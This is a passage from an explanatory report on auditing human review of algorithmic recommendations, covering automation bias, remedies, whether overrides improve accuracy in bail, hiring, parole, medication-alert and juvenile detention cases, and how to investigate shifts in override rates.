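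The same doubt about rubber-stamping arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and ask the user's permission before some steps. Approval rates for these steps are not comparable with acceptance rates for decisions about people, because the user chose the task, can often see and undo the result, and may approve dozens of small steps in one job, each counted separately. A benefits reviewer makes one decision per claim, and the consequences fall on an absent claimant.

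### Remedies for weak checking

Research supports some remedies better than others. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which mapped existing reviews of the subject, found that these reviews generally offered remedies as recommendations or design principles, without combining the evidence on how well each one works.

The most direct remedy for deference is to have reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. In Douglas County, teams with access to a risk score discussed the report and reached a view before opening the score. Across the recordings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In both, the team had decided not to investigate a report and reconsidered because the score was high.

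The teams stayed independent of the score, perhaps too much so. They never questioned it when it agreed with them, and they usually explained it away when it didn't, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to old events. Some of those explanations were reasonable, since the score did not take the current report into account. Even so, a county gets little for its money if its teams ignore the tool. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Fogliato and colleagues say the experimental evidence on asking for a decision first is mixed.

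A compromise is to hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded a decision, which the reviewer can then change. This takes less time than hiding it in every case, and it gives the office a continuous record of how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the recommendation.

The case for lower caseloads is strong but mostly indirect. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, found that how intensively people verified the system's output influenced the quality of their decisions. Neither source shows what happens when an employer cuts caseloads. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered in Allegheny County that staff could consult the original records, had time to do so and had learned the job before the tool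 arrived. Newer staff may lack that earlier experience, and extra time alone would not provide it.

An office can estimate how much staff time longer reviews would take. The benefits team whose reviews fell from nine minutes to five would need about 27 more hours a month to spend nine minutes on each of its 400 monthly cases again. If the longer reviews prevented all of its 35 or so extra wrong decisions over eight months, preventing each one would take about six hours of staff time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do.

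None of these studies tested whether giving reasons for acceptances improves checking. The idea is plausible, because research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found less automation bias when people expected to account for their decisions. The reason has to refer to something in the file. A reviewer can type "agree with system" without opening the file, but "payslips for March and April match the declared income" is hard to write without looking.

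Withholding the system's weakest recommendations may help too. In the knee-scan trial, wrong advice misled clinicians most often where the system was least certain, although the researchers had warned them about those cases. Using the existing answers, the researchers estimated that hiding the advice on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the misled diagnoses, lost only 3% of the corrections, and reduced total mistakes by about 9%. Nobody ran the trial again to check this. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding predictions helped when people were better than the model and did harm when the model was better. An office that withholds recommendations should count the affected cases as referrals.

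Explanations are a less promising remedy. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports on a study in which biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The Allegheny tool displayed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

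The form of the advice may matter more over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article about his own experiments, Spatola (2026) says that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the finding supports repeating the seeded tests after reviewers have used a system for a while.

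Most remedies have little evidence behind them, so an office should measure the detection rate before and after it introduces one. To have an 80% chance of confirming a recovery from 32% to 62%, it would need about 40 seeded cases in each period. Confirming a rise from 50% to 62% with the same chance would take about 260 in each, which is realistic only for a large office or over several years.

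## Testing whether frequent overrides improve decisions

An office whose reviewers override many recommendations should check whether its final decisions are more accurate than the recommendations. The check is simple if the right answer to every case eventually becomes clear, but often the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

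### Comparing recommendations with final decisions

The office establishes the right answer for each case in a set, then counts how many recommendations and how many final decisions were correct. It has to use the same cases for both counts because reviewers tend to override in difficult cases, so comparing errors in overridden cases with errors in accepted ones could make good reviewers look bad.

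When there are only two possible outcomes, the two counts can differ only because of overrides. Suppose 26 of the benefits office's 32 overrides in a month corrected a wrong recommendation and six changed a correct one. The overrides prevented a net 20 wrong decisions, which lowers the error rate by five percentage points on a caseload of 400. The office can work this out without re-reviewing the 368 accepted cases. A split of 18 to 14 would be much weaker evidence, because tossing a coin 32 times produces a gap at least that large about 60% of the time.

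Risk levels need a different comparison, because a single outcome cannot prove a rating of "moderate risk" right or wrong. A common method is to pair each person who reoffended with each person who did not, and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the person who reoffended had the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%. An analyst can compare the percentages for the ratings before and after overrides, much as the EBA expects banks to test credit grades before and after overrides.

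McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, compared risk levels before and after overrides for a statewide sample of young people in Ohio. Both predicted reoffending, but the original levels predicted it better.

That result does not prove that the overrides did harm, because a rating can change the outcome it is meant to predict. If a worker raises a boy's risk level and closer supervision keeps him out of trouble, the higher rating will look like a mistake. But McCafferty notes that treating a low-risk youth as high-risk may make him more likely to offend, which would make a mistaken override look correct.

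### When the outcome is missing

In lending and detention, staff can usually observe the outcome after a downward override, which grants a loan or release that the tool advised against, but not after an upward one, which denies it. Most of Sedgwick County's overrides sent youths to detention, so the county cannot observe what those youths would have done if staff had followed the form.

Most earlier studies of detention forms left out youths whom staff had initially detained, according to *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI) Validation Study* (Schlossman, Betsinger and Altekruse, 2025). This distorts the results because those youths are typically at higher risk of reoffending. The 2025 study included them among its 603 young people in Maryland by using survival analysis, which can account for how long each person was free to offend. A youth detained for a week can enter the analysis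 on release, but one held until his hearing still has no outcome to analyse.

The simplest way to deal with missing outcomes is to calculate bounds, which are the results under the best and worst assumptions. Suppose a lender's system recommends approving 1,000 applicants and a loan officer refuses 200 of them. As in the earlier lending example, a default costs £4,000 and refusing a good borrower loses £1,000 in profit. If all 200 would have defaulted, the overrides saved £800,000. If none would have, they cost £200,000. The lender can't tell from this range whether the overrides helped, but bounds become useful when only a few outcomes are missing.

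### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

The lender can do better if it assigns applicants to officers at random. Each officer then has a similar mix of borrowers, so differences in how many they refuse provide information about the people refused. In this example, three officers each receive 1,000 applicants the system recommended approving.

| Officer | Applicants refused | Default rate among those approved | Estimated default rate among those refused |
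|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 4% | 14% |
| Moderate | 200 | 5% | 15% |
| Lenient | 100 | 6% | 16% |

The default rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 more approvals. If that trend continues, approving everyone would produce a default rate of 7%, or 70 defaults per 1,000. The moderate officer's 800 approvals led to 40 defaults, so the other 30 would have been among the 200 people refused. Refusing those 200 people avoided £120,000 in losses but gave up £170,000 in profit, a net cost of £50,000.

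This calculation depends on two assumptions. Applicants must be assigned to officers at random, since an officer who receives the weakest applicants will have more defaults no matter how well she chooses. The trend must also continue beyond the most lenient officer, which is easier to believe if that officer approves 98% of applicants than if she approves 70%.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied the method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The court's shift system made the choice of judge close to random for people arrested at the same time and place. The researchers defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

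A strict judge may have less misconduct among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Simple bounds would have put the share of judges who did worse between 0% and 98%. When the researchers took a more cautious approach, extending the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and using bounds for everyone else, at least 87% of the judges still did worse.

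The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results are therefore probably not explained by judges pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violence rather than missed hearings. The journal version, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), reports the same figure of 90%.

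An office should be wary of using this method to rank its staff. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, but the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to be reliable.

### Hiring against a test

Employers, like lenders, never see how the applicants they reject would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. This figure is not comparable to an override rate, which is calculated differently.

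The test was useful overall, since employees hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with stays about 6% shorter, or roughly six days on a typical stay of 99 days. The researchers had figures on hourly output for about a quarter of employees, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work.

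Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, so there is data on how long they stayed. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

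The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. This is less likely in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the results held when the researchers looked only at those pools.

### Expert panels and medication alerts

When outcomes are missing or slow to appear, experts can read the case file and judge whether an override was justified. Hospitals have used this method to study prescribing software, whose alerts doctors dismiss very often. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

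The type of alert explains some of this variation. Reviewers accepted at least 63% of allergy-alert overrides in every study that assessed them, but between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts. In two studies of intensive care units in the second half of 2016, reviewers accepted 82% of the drug-interaction overrides in one and none in the other. Doctors in the two units may have behaved differently, but each research team also developed its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right.

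An acceptable reason also does not guarantee a good result. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave, but it helps the patient only if someone then does the monitoring. Five of the 23 studies examined patient harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

Reviewers may also judge someone more harshly if they know the person overrides often. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers assessed 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. They knew the sample might include frequent overriders, but not how often any individual had overridden alerts.

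People who override often can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight drug-interaction overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

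A panel that sees only overrides learns nothing about the alerts that doctors followed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts, both followed and overridden, at an emergency department in Seoul. Only 28 of the alerts, or 7%, were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts and 15 of the 28 relevant ones. They did far better than if they had followed every alert, and override precision was 96% (340 of 355 overrides), but they dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts.

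These figures probably overstate how poor the alerts were, because the researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only weakly on whether a doctor's response was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.28. In the hospital's log, doctors appeared to have followed 182 alerts, but at least 155 of these were really overrides, often because a doctor had cancelled the prescription and then reordered the same drug within 48 hours. An office that used a log like this to compare accuracy would count many overrides as accepted decisions.

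### Why some reviewers improve on the system

The Seoul doctors had two advantages over the judges and hiring managers. They could see each patient's condition, which the alerts' fixed rules ignored. The alerts were also wrong so often that doctors could reject nearly all of them and be right most of the time, whereas a fairly accurate system is harder to improve on.

About 10% of the judges in the bail study did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, so nobody could have identified them from their override rates. Political affiliation and years of experience did not distinguish them either, although former police officers were less likely to outperform the algorithm.

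To find out what the better judges were doing differently, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The two models performed almost equally well, so both groups seem to have used that information in much the same way. The better judges' real decisions were more accurate than their model's predictions, while the other judges' decisions were less accurate than their model's. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information the algorithm did not use.

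The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, they said they placed more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they placed more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, but an office could look for similar patterns in reviewers' notes.

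Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to more complex jobs. They cite research in which experts assessing scientific proposals picked up useful information that was missing from applicants' CVs. The recruiters in their own study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had less opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

Recent experiments with AI also have mixed results. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, many participants were untrained, and overrides caused more errors than they corrected. In the knee-scan trial, the clinicians who saw the AI system's advice also had the scan and knew how to read it, and they made fewer than half as many mistakes as the system itself.

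Reviewers whose overrides improve one system's decisions may worsen those of a better system, so an office should repeat the comparison after a major upgrade. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's points-based algorithm with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

### Why each direction needs its own test

Upward and downward overrides can have different effects, which a combined result would hide. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole in Georgia, where an algorithm recommends one of three levels of supervision and officers can choose another. Their main sample was 8,352 people whose scores were close to the boundary between two levels.

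| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Of all the people whose recommendations officers overrode, 58% were arrested again, which suggests that overrides helped a little. Looking at upward and downward overrides separately suggests that the whole benefit came from the upward ones. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, the people who received stricter supervision had fewer past drug arrests. The researchers used the random assignment of parole officers to account for such differences. They concluded that stricter supervision reduced reoffending and that lighter supervision had no significant effect.

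If that is right, both kinds of override were useful, because lighter supervision saved staff time without a clear increase in crime. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small increase. The study is also a working paper, and one of its authors works for the department that supervises the parolees.

Officers raised the supervision level of people who then reoffended less than average, so a test of predictive accuracy alone would have counted these upward overrides as mistakes. The same thing may have happened in Ohio. When a decision is meant to change someone's behaviour, an office has to estimate the override's effect as well as check whether the reviewer predicted the outcome.

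In the bail study, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain but only 12% of recommendations to release. The published averages imply that about 29% of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice went on to commit misconduct, compared with about 14% of those released in line with it. The court cannot decide from accuracy figures whether a 29% risk justifies holding someone in jail, because that depends on the value of liberty and safety. It also has no outcomes to count for defendants detained against the algorithm's advice, because they were not released.

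Reducing downward overrides does not necessarily make the public safer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates changed little.

### Overrides for mercy, law or policy

Some overrides have nothing to do with whether the recommendation was accurate. A benefits officer might cancel the recovery of a debt because the claimant is dying, while accepting that the system calculated the debt correctly. An analyst who scored this override as an error would be wrongly assuming that the officer disputed the calculation.

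The bail study could score judges on defendants' misconduct because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of it. Sentencing judges can lawfully pursue several aims, and Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing algorithms often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them. A judge who gives a shorter sentence than the risk score suggests may be predicting poorly, or may think a longer sentence would be out of proportion to the crime.

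In Maryland, the detention form's risk score includes only factors that predicted a new arrest or a missed court date. Most features of the current offence predicted neither, so the state has separate rules for serious offences. Staff must detain youths accused of the most serious offences whatever their score. In other cases, staff can choose a stricter response because the alleged offence was particularly violent. That choice may be correct under the state's policy even if the youth was unlikely to offend again before the hearing.

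Policy can also favour release. Hennepin County, Minnesota, automatically detains youths who score 15 or more on its risk assessment form until a judge reviews the case. *Revalidation of the JDC Risk Assessment Instrument* (Hurley Swayze, 2018) found that youths who scored 13 or 14 had some of the highest rates of new charges and missed hearings. The county's advisory committee still decided not to lower the cut-off, because detaining more children conflicted with its programme to reduce detention. It looked for ways to give these youths more support or supervision instead.

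An office can use reason codes to separate these overrides before it tests accuracy. For an override based on law, an auditor should check whether the legal rule applied to the case. For one based on policy, the auditor should check whether staff treated similar cases alike. Overrides made out of mercy are harder to assess, but the office can compare who receives them. If officers cancel debts for 8% of seriously ill claimants in one ethnic group and 2% in another, the office should find out why.

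The office should still record what happens after these overrides. If 30% of the people a court releases on compassionate grounds miss their hearings, compared with 15% of other defendants, the court may decide that the higher rate is acceptable, but it should know the rate. The office should also read a sample of the notes, because a reviewer who predicts poorly could avoid scrutiny by recording every override as an act of mercy.

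## Investigating the cause of a deviation

Investigators should first check that the override rate is right, and look at individual reviewers only after testing the other explanations. A sensible order is:

1. data and counting errors
2. case mix
3. changes to the system
4. changes to policy or to the screen
5. workload and incentives
6. individual reviewers.

This order adapts the "pyramid model", which hospitals use when a death rate looks unusual. The model comes from *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance* (Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues, 2004) and has five levels: data, case mix, structure, process of care and the individual. *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* explains that data form the base because they cause the most variation, and individuals are at the top because they cause the least. The model is still in official use,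 for example in Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024). The version for overrides replaces structure and process of care with the system, the rules, the screen and the workload.

### Why individuals come last

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 142 patients between 1993 and 2000. Researchers later applied a CUSUM to doctors' death rates for those years to see whether it would have caught him. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (Guthrie, Love and colleagues, 2008) reports that it flagged 3.3% of doctors. Shipman was among them but did not have the most extreme figures, and investigations of the others found no cause for concern.

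*An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality* (Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, 2004) looked for an explanation for two of the flagged doctors. Investigations of this kind found that some doctors had more patients who died in nursing homes (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013, *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*), so starting with the doctors' conduct would have put innocent people under suspicion of murder.

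Wrongly accusing a reviewer because of an unusual override rate does damage. Colleagues who hear about it may start overriding a few cases a month to look normal, which would make the rate useless as a measure. Individual rates are also the least reliable, because they are based on the fewest cases.

The pyramid ranks the causes of variation in hospital outcomes, and the ranking may differ for overrides. But the early checks also take the least time. Recounting a log might take an afternoon, while re-reviewing 200 cases at 14 minutes each takes about 47 hours.

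Managers who follow this order may settle for the first harmless explanation. Mid Staffordshire did this when it blamed data coding for its high death rates, and an investigation later found severe failings in its emergency care, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Investigators should therefore test each explanation and work to a deadline, such as the 30 days Queensland gives hospitals to review the most serious unfavourable results. They should also depart from the order when they have direct evidence about a person, such as a colleague's report that someone approves files without opening them.

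### What each cause predicts

| Possible cause | What it predicts in the data | Test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Data or counting error | The recorded rate changes when someone alters the log or the reason codes, but reviewers' decisions do not | Recount overrides by comparing recommended and final outcomes |
| Case mix | The rate is steady within each type of case, but the proportions have changed | Recalculate the expected rate for the current mix |
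| System change | The rate changes with a new version, for nearly all reviewers | Run the old version on the same cases and compare its error rate |
| Policy or screen change | The rate changes on the date of the new rule or screen, mostly in the cases it affects | Compare affected cases with unaffected ones, or with an office that changed later |
| Workload or incentives | Overrides and review times both fall when caseloads rise or a target is close | Compare busy and quiet weeks, and teams with and without the target |
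| Individual reviewers | A few people account for the change, and everyone else's rate is the same as before | Recalculate the rate without them |

How the override rate has changed over time helps to narrow the list of possible causes. In *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals*, Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker (2007) advise that if results worsened abruptly, investigators should look for what else changed at the time, and if results have been poor throughout, they should look for a systematic underlying problem. An abrupt fall in overrides may coincide with a software release, while a gradual fall is more likely to come from growing caseloads or complacency.

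Mohammed and Stevens recommend looking separately at the two numbers in a ratio. They studied an English hospital trust whose standardised mortality ratio (actual deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100) had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Most of the rise was at one of its two hospitals, where the ratio went from 105 to 130. Deaths there were stable, but expected deaths had fallen. Either the patients were healthier and care had worsened, or the records had begun to understate how ill the patients were.

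The hospital's patients were about as old as before, a similar share were emergencies, and they were staying longer, none of which suggests healthier patients. However, staff had been recording fewer secondary diagnoses per patient, so the statistical model rated the patients as less ill. The researchers concluded that this change in recording explained part of the rise, but could not say how much.

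The same thing can happen to an adjusted override rate. If staff start recording more cases as complex, the expected number of overrides rises and the adjusted rate falls, even though reviewers are making the same decisions. Problems like this are common when monitoring begins. Queensland's first round of investigations found many coding errors. Finding them frustrated hospitals and doctors but was likely to improve the data.

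Policy changes are easy to miss because they may leave no trace in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. One alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. In April 2023, overrides of this alert rose sharply, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews with clinicians and managers revealed several causes, including that the group had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, except around high-risk patients.

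The order in which people do their work can also raise the override rate. Doctors at Mayo overrode another alert, for unverified home medications, 99% of the time. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Individual override rates would have made the doctors look careless, when they had only opened the list early.

### A fall from 32 overrides to 12

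Suppose the benefits office expects 32 overrides in a month of 400 cases but records only 12. This is below its statistical limit, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Recounting the overrides by comparing recommended and final outcomes also gives 12, which rules out a logging error. Complex cases still make up 20% of the total, so a change in case mix is not the cause either. Even if every case had been simple, the office would have expected about 18 overrides.

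The supplier installed a new version of the system at the start of the month, and the office lost two staff, so the remaining reviewers have had less time for each case. The system may have improved, or reviewers may be checking less carefully. Either would explain the 12 overrides.

| | At launch | If the system improved | If checking lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
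| Detection rate (d) | 62% | 62% | 20% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Overrides in 400 cases | 32 | 12 | 12 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 25 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 22 | 10 | 36 |
| Errors expected in 200 accepted cases | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Investigators could not tell from reading the 12 overrides whether the system had improved or checking had lapsed. They would expect about six of the overrides to be corrections if the system had improved and about eight if checking had lapsed, and that difference is too small to detect in 12 cases.

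The accepted cases are much more informative. If the system improved, wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted make up 0.025 × 0.38, or 0.95%, of all cases. Reviewers accepted 97% of cases, so about 1% of accepted decisions are wrong, or about two in a sample of 200. If checking lapsed, accepted errors make up 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, of all cases, or about 16 in a sample of the same size.

The office therefore draws 200 of the 388 accepted cases at random for blind re-review. Before anyone opens a file, it decides to treat six or fewer errors as evidence that the system has improved, and seven or more as evidence that checking has lapsed. The chance of seven or more errors is about 0.4% if the system has improved as assumed, and the chance of six or fewer is even lower if checking has lapsed as assumed.

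Suppose the re-review finds 15 errors, which implies about 29 in all 388 accepted cases. If eight of the 12 overrides were corrections, the system made about 37 mistakes in 400 cases, or 9%, and reviewers caught 22% of them. In that case, the new version is no better than the old one, and reviewers are missing most of its mistakes. If the re-review had instead found two errors, and six of the overrides had been corrections, the system's error rate would be about 2.5% and the detection rate about 60%. The office could then take the lower override rate as a sign that the system had improved.

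A result close to the dividing line would suggest both that the system had improved and that reviewing had lapsed. With an error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 36% and a false override rate of 1.25%, the office would again record 12 overrides, and the sample would contain six or seven errors. The office should then treat the lapse as real, because the improvement in the system is hiding some of the lapse's effect.

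A panel should settle every disagreement before anyone counts the errors. If the second reviewers wrongly disagreed with 4% of correct decisions, the sample would appear to contain about ten errors even if the system had improved. The office would then mistake the improvement for a lapse.

The office has eight reviewers with 50 cases each, and each would normally override about four. One careless reviewer cannot explain a loss of 20 overrides, because at least five reviewers would have to stop overriding altogether to lose that many. If the 15 errors are spread across the team and review times fell when the two staff left, workload is the likely cause. To check this, the office could restore the old caseload for half the team and see whether their detection rate recovers.

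### Nebraska's juvenile detention review

When police in Nebraska want to detain a youth, a probation officer fills in a points form much like the one in Kansas. A score of 5 or less means release without restriction, 6 to 9 means release with an alternative such as an electronic monitor, and 10 or more means detention. An officer needs a supervisor's approval to override the form. A guide from the Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), the charity that helped the state revise its form in 2013, includes a checklist for troubleshooting override rates that are too high.

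*Analysis of the Nebraska Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (Moore and Hobbs, 2015) examined 1,812 forms completed from September 2013 to August 2014 and found that officers had overridden 45% of them. Of the 813 overrides, 755 (93%) were upward. The review gives a figure of 97%, but that fits only the youths who ended up in detention. Almost half of the 1,191 youths whom officers detained had scores that recommended release.

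Officers gave "other" as the reason for 65.8% of overrides. The next most common reason, at 11.7%, was that a parent or other responsible adult would not take the youth home, which is not grounds for detention under the Kansas guide. In the notes under "other", officers most often described the youth as a flight risk. They also mentioned running away, warrants or court orders, and danger to the youth or the community.

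"Flight risk" can mean different things. Nebraska law allowed detention if a youth seemed likely to "flee the jurisdiction of the court". Voices for Children, an advocacy group, pointed out that a youth who leaves for California is not the same as one who goes to his grandmother's house without permission. Moore and Hobbs recommended defining the term in relation to the law, and either restricting the use of "other" or requiring a supervisor to verify it separately.

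Some of the 45% override rate may come from miscounting. Officers detained 476 youths who came in on warrants, but the forms did not consistently record the type of warrant. If a court had already ordered detention, the case should not count toward the rate. At the extreme, if all 476 were compulsory detentions recorded as overrides, the rate for the remaining youths would be 337 out of 1,336, or 25%, still more than twice Sedgwick County's 11%. In some other cases, officers seemed to have filled in the form after deciding to detain the youth, so the score could not have influenced their decision.

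A few unusual officers probably don't explain the overrides either. Override rates ranged from 23% to 59% across the state's 12 probation districts, so officers in every district often disagreed with the form, and local practice made a large difference. Officers also overrode scores that were far from borderline. Of the 435 youths they moved to secure detention, 110 had scores in the range for release without any restriction, at least seven points below the cut-off for secure detention. Officers either knew something important that the form left out or were using a different standard.

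Moore and Hobbs concluded that the form appeared to predict risk, but advised caution because of the high override rate. Of the 621 youths whom officers released, 91% had no new offence before their next hearing, and 93% of those with a scheduled hearing attended it. The reviewers recommended a statewide standard for override rates, better training and more complete records.

There was no way to know what the detained youths would have done at home. Officers had presumably kept back the ones who worried them most, so the good results among released youths do not show that the others were safe to release or that detaining them prevented anything. Voices for Children recognised this gap but still urged the probation service to encourage officers to trust the scores, especially for medium-risk youths.

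A later study makes that advice look doubtful. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,604 cases from about five years. The state had hired another organisation to test the form in 2020, but that work ended without a final report. According to a summary from the Nebraska Administrative Office of the Courts and Probation (2025), officers were still overriding 40% of recommendations, and they had moved 33% of youths to detention against the form's advice. In pairs where only one youth had missed a hearing, that youth had the higher score 43% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. For new referrals to probation, the figure was 47%.

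These figures may understate the form's accuracy. Researchers could test predictions only for youths who were not detained for long, and the high scorers among them may have been those whom officers or judges had good reason to trust. But the form's poor performance is still a plausible cause of frequent overrides, and officers said in focus groups and surveys that they lacked confidence in it. When the researchers changed the points for each item to fit Nebraska's own data, the two figures rose to 65% and 66%.

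The form's weakness does not justify the overrides. Only 4% of the youths missed a hearing and 18% had a new referral, so many of those the officers detained would probably have caused no trouble. Nebraska seems to have had both a poor form and overly cautious officers, and a target for the override rate would have addressed only one of these problems.

### Who should investigate

The team's own manager is a poor choice of investigator, because the cause may be a target or instruction that the manager gave. The system's supplier and the people who chose the system also have an interest in the answer. After Shipman's crimes, a public inquiry recommended that local health bodies use shared teams, rather than their own staff, to investigate serious complaints about patient care. These teams would be trained to keep "their minds open to all possibilities", according to the recommendations reproduced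 by the HCPC (2005), a UK regulator of health professions. Small organisations could similarly investigate each other's override rates.

Outsiders still need help from people who know the work. At the Mayo Clinic, a panel of more than 30 specialists was unfamiliar with the isolation alert, and staff from the affected site helped explain the rise. Queensland expects reviewers to consult at least one clinician and one specialist in medical coding. The hospital writes its own response, and a separate committee decides whether the review was adequate. This arrangement is cheaper than an outside investigation and suits less serious deviations, but the committee depends on what the hospital chooses to report.

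Nebraska's probation service contracted university researchers, who still published an unflattering override rate. Voices for Children praised the service for releasing the results. The failed attempt in 2020 shows why it is useful to agree at the start that the investigator will deliver a written report, even if the data are too poor for firm conclusions.

### Evidence to preserve

The investigator should secure the evidence before telling staff about the investigation, because routine deletion and well-meant corrections can destroy it. The most important items are:

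- the log, with its edit history and the definitions in force at the time
- the old and new versions of the system, with their settings and the input data for each case
- copies of the screens that reviewers saw
- emails, targets, rotas and training materials from before and after the change
- the case files, including those for accepted recommendations.

The old version of the system is the easiest evidence to lose. If the supplier has replaced it without keeping a copy, nobody can run it on current cases to see whether the new version makes fewer mistakes. Contracts should require suppliers to keep earlier versions for this comparison.

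Recorded reasons need checking before anyone relies on them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Staff had typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". More informative notes can separate causes that a list of codes would combine. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which covered an alert about blood pressure treatment for kidney patients, some doctors wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and others wrote that the decision belonged to another doctor. More accurate advice might resolve the first problem, but the second requires sending the alert to someone else.

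### Interviewing reviewers

Interviews are better for finding out what changed than whether someone was checking. People may answer sincerely and still be wrong about their own attention, like the clinicians in the knee-scan trial who denied that the system had misled them.

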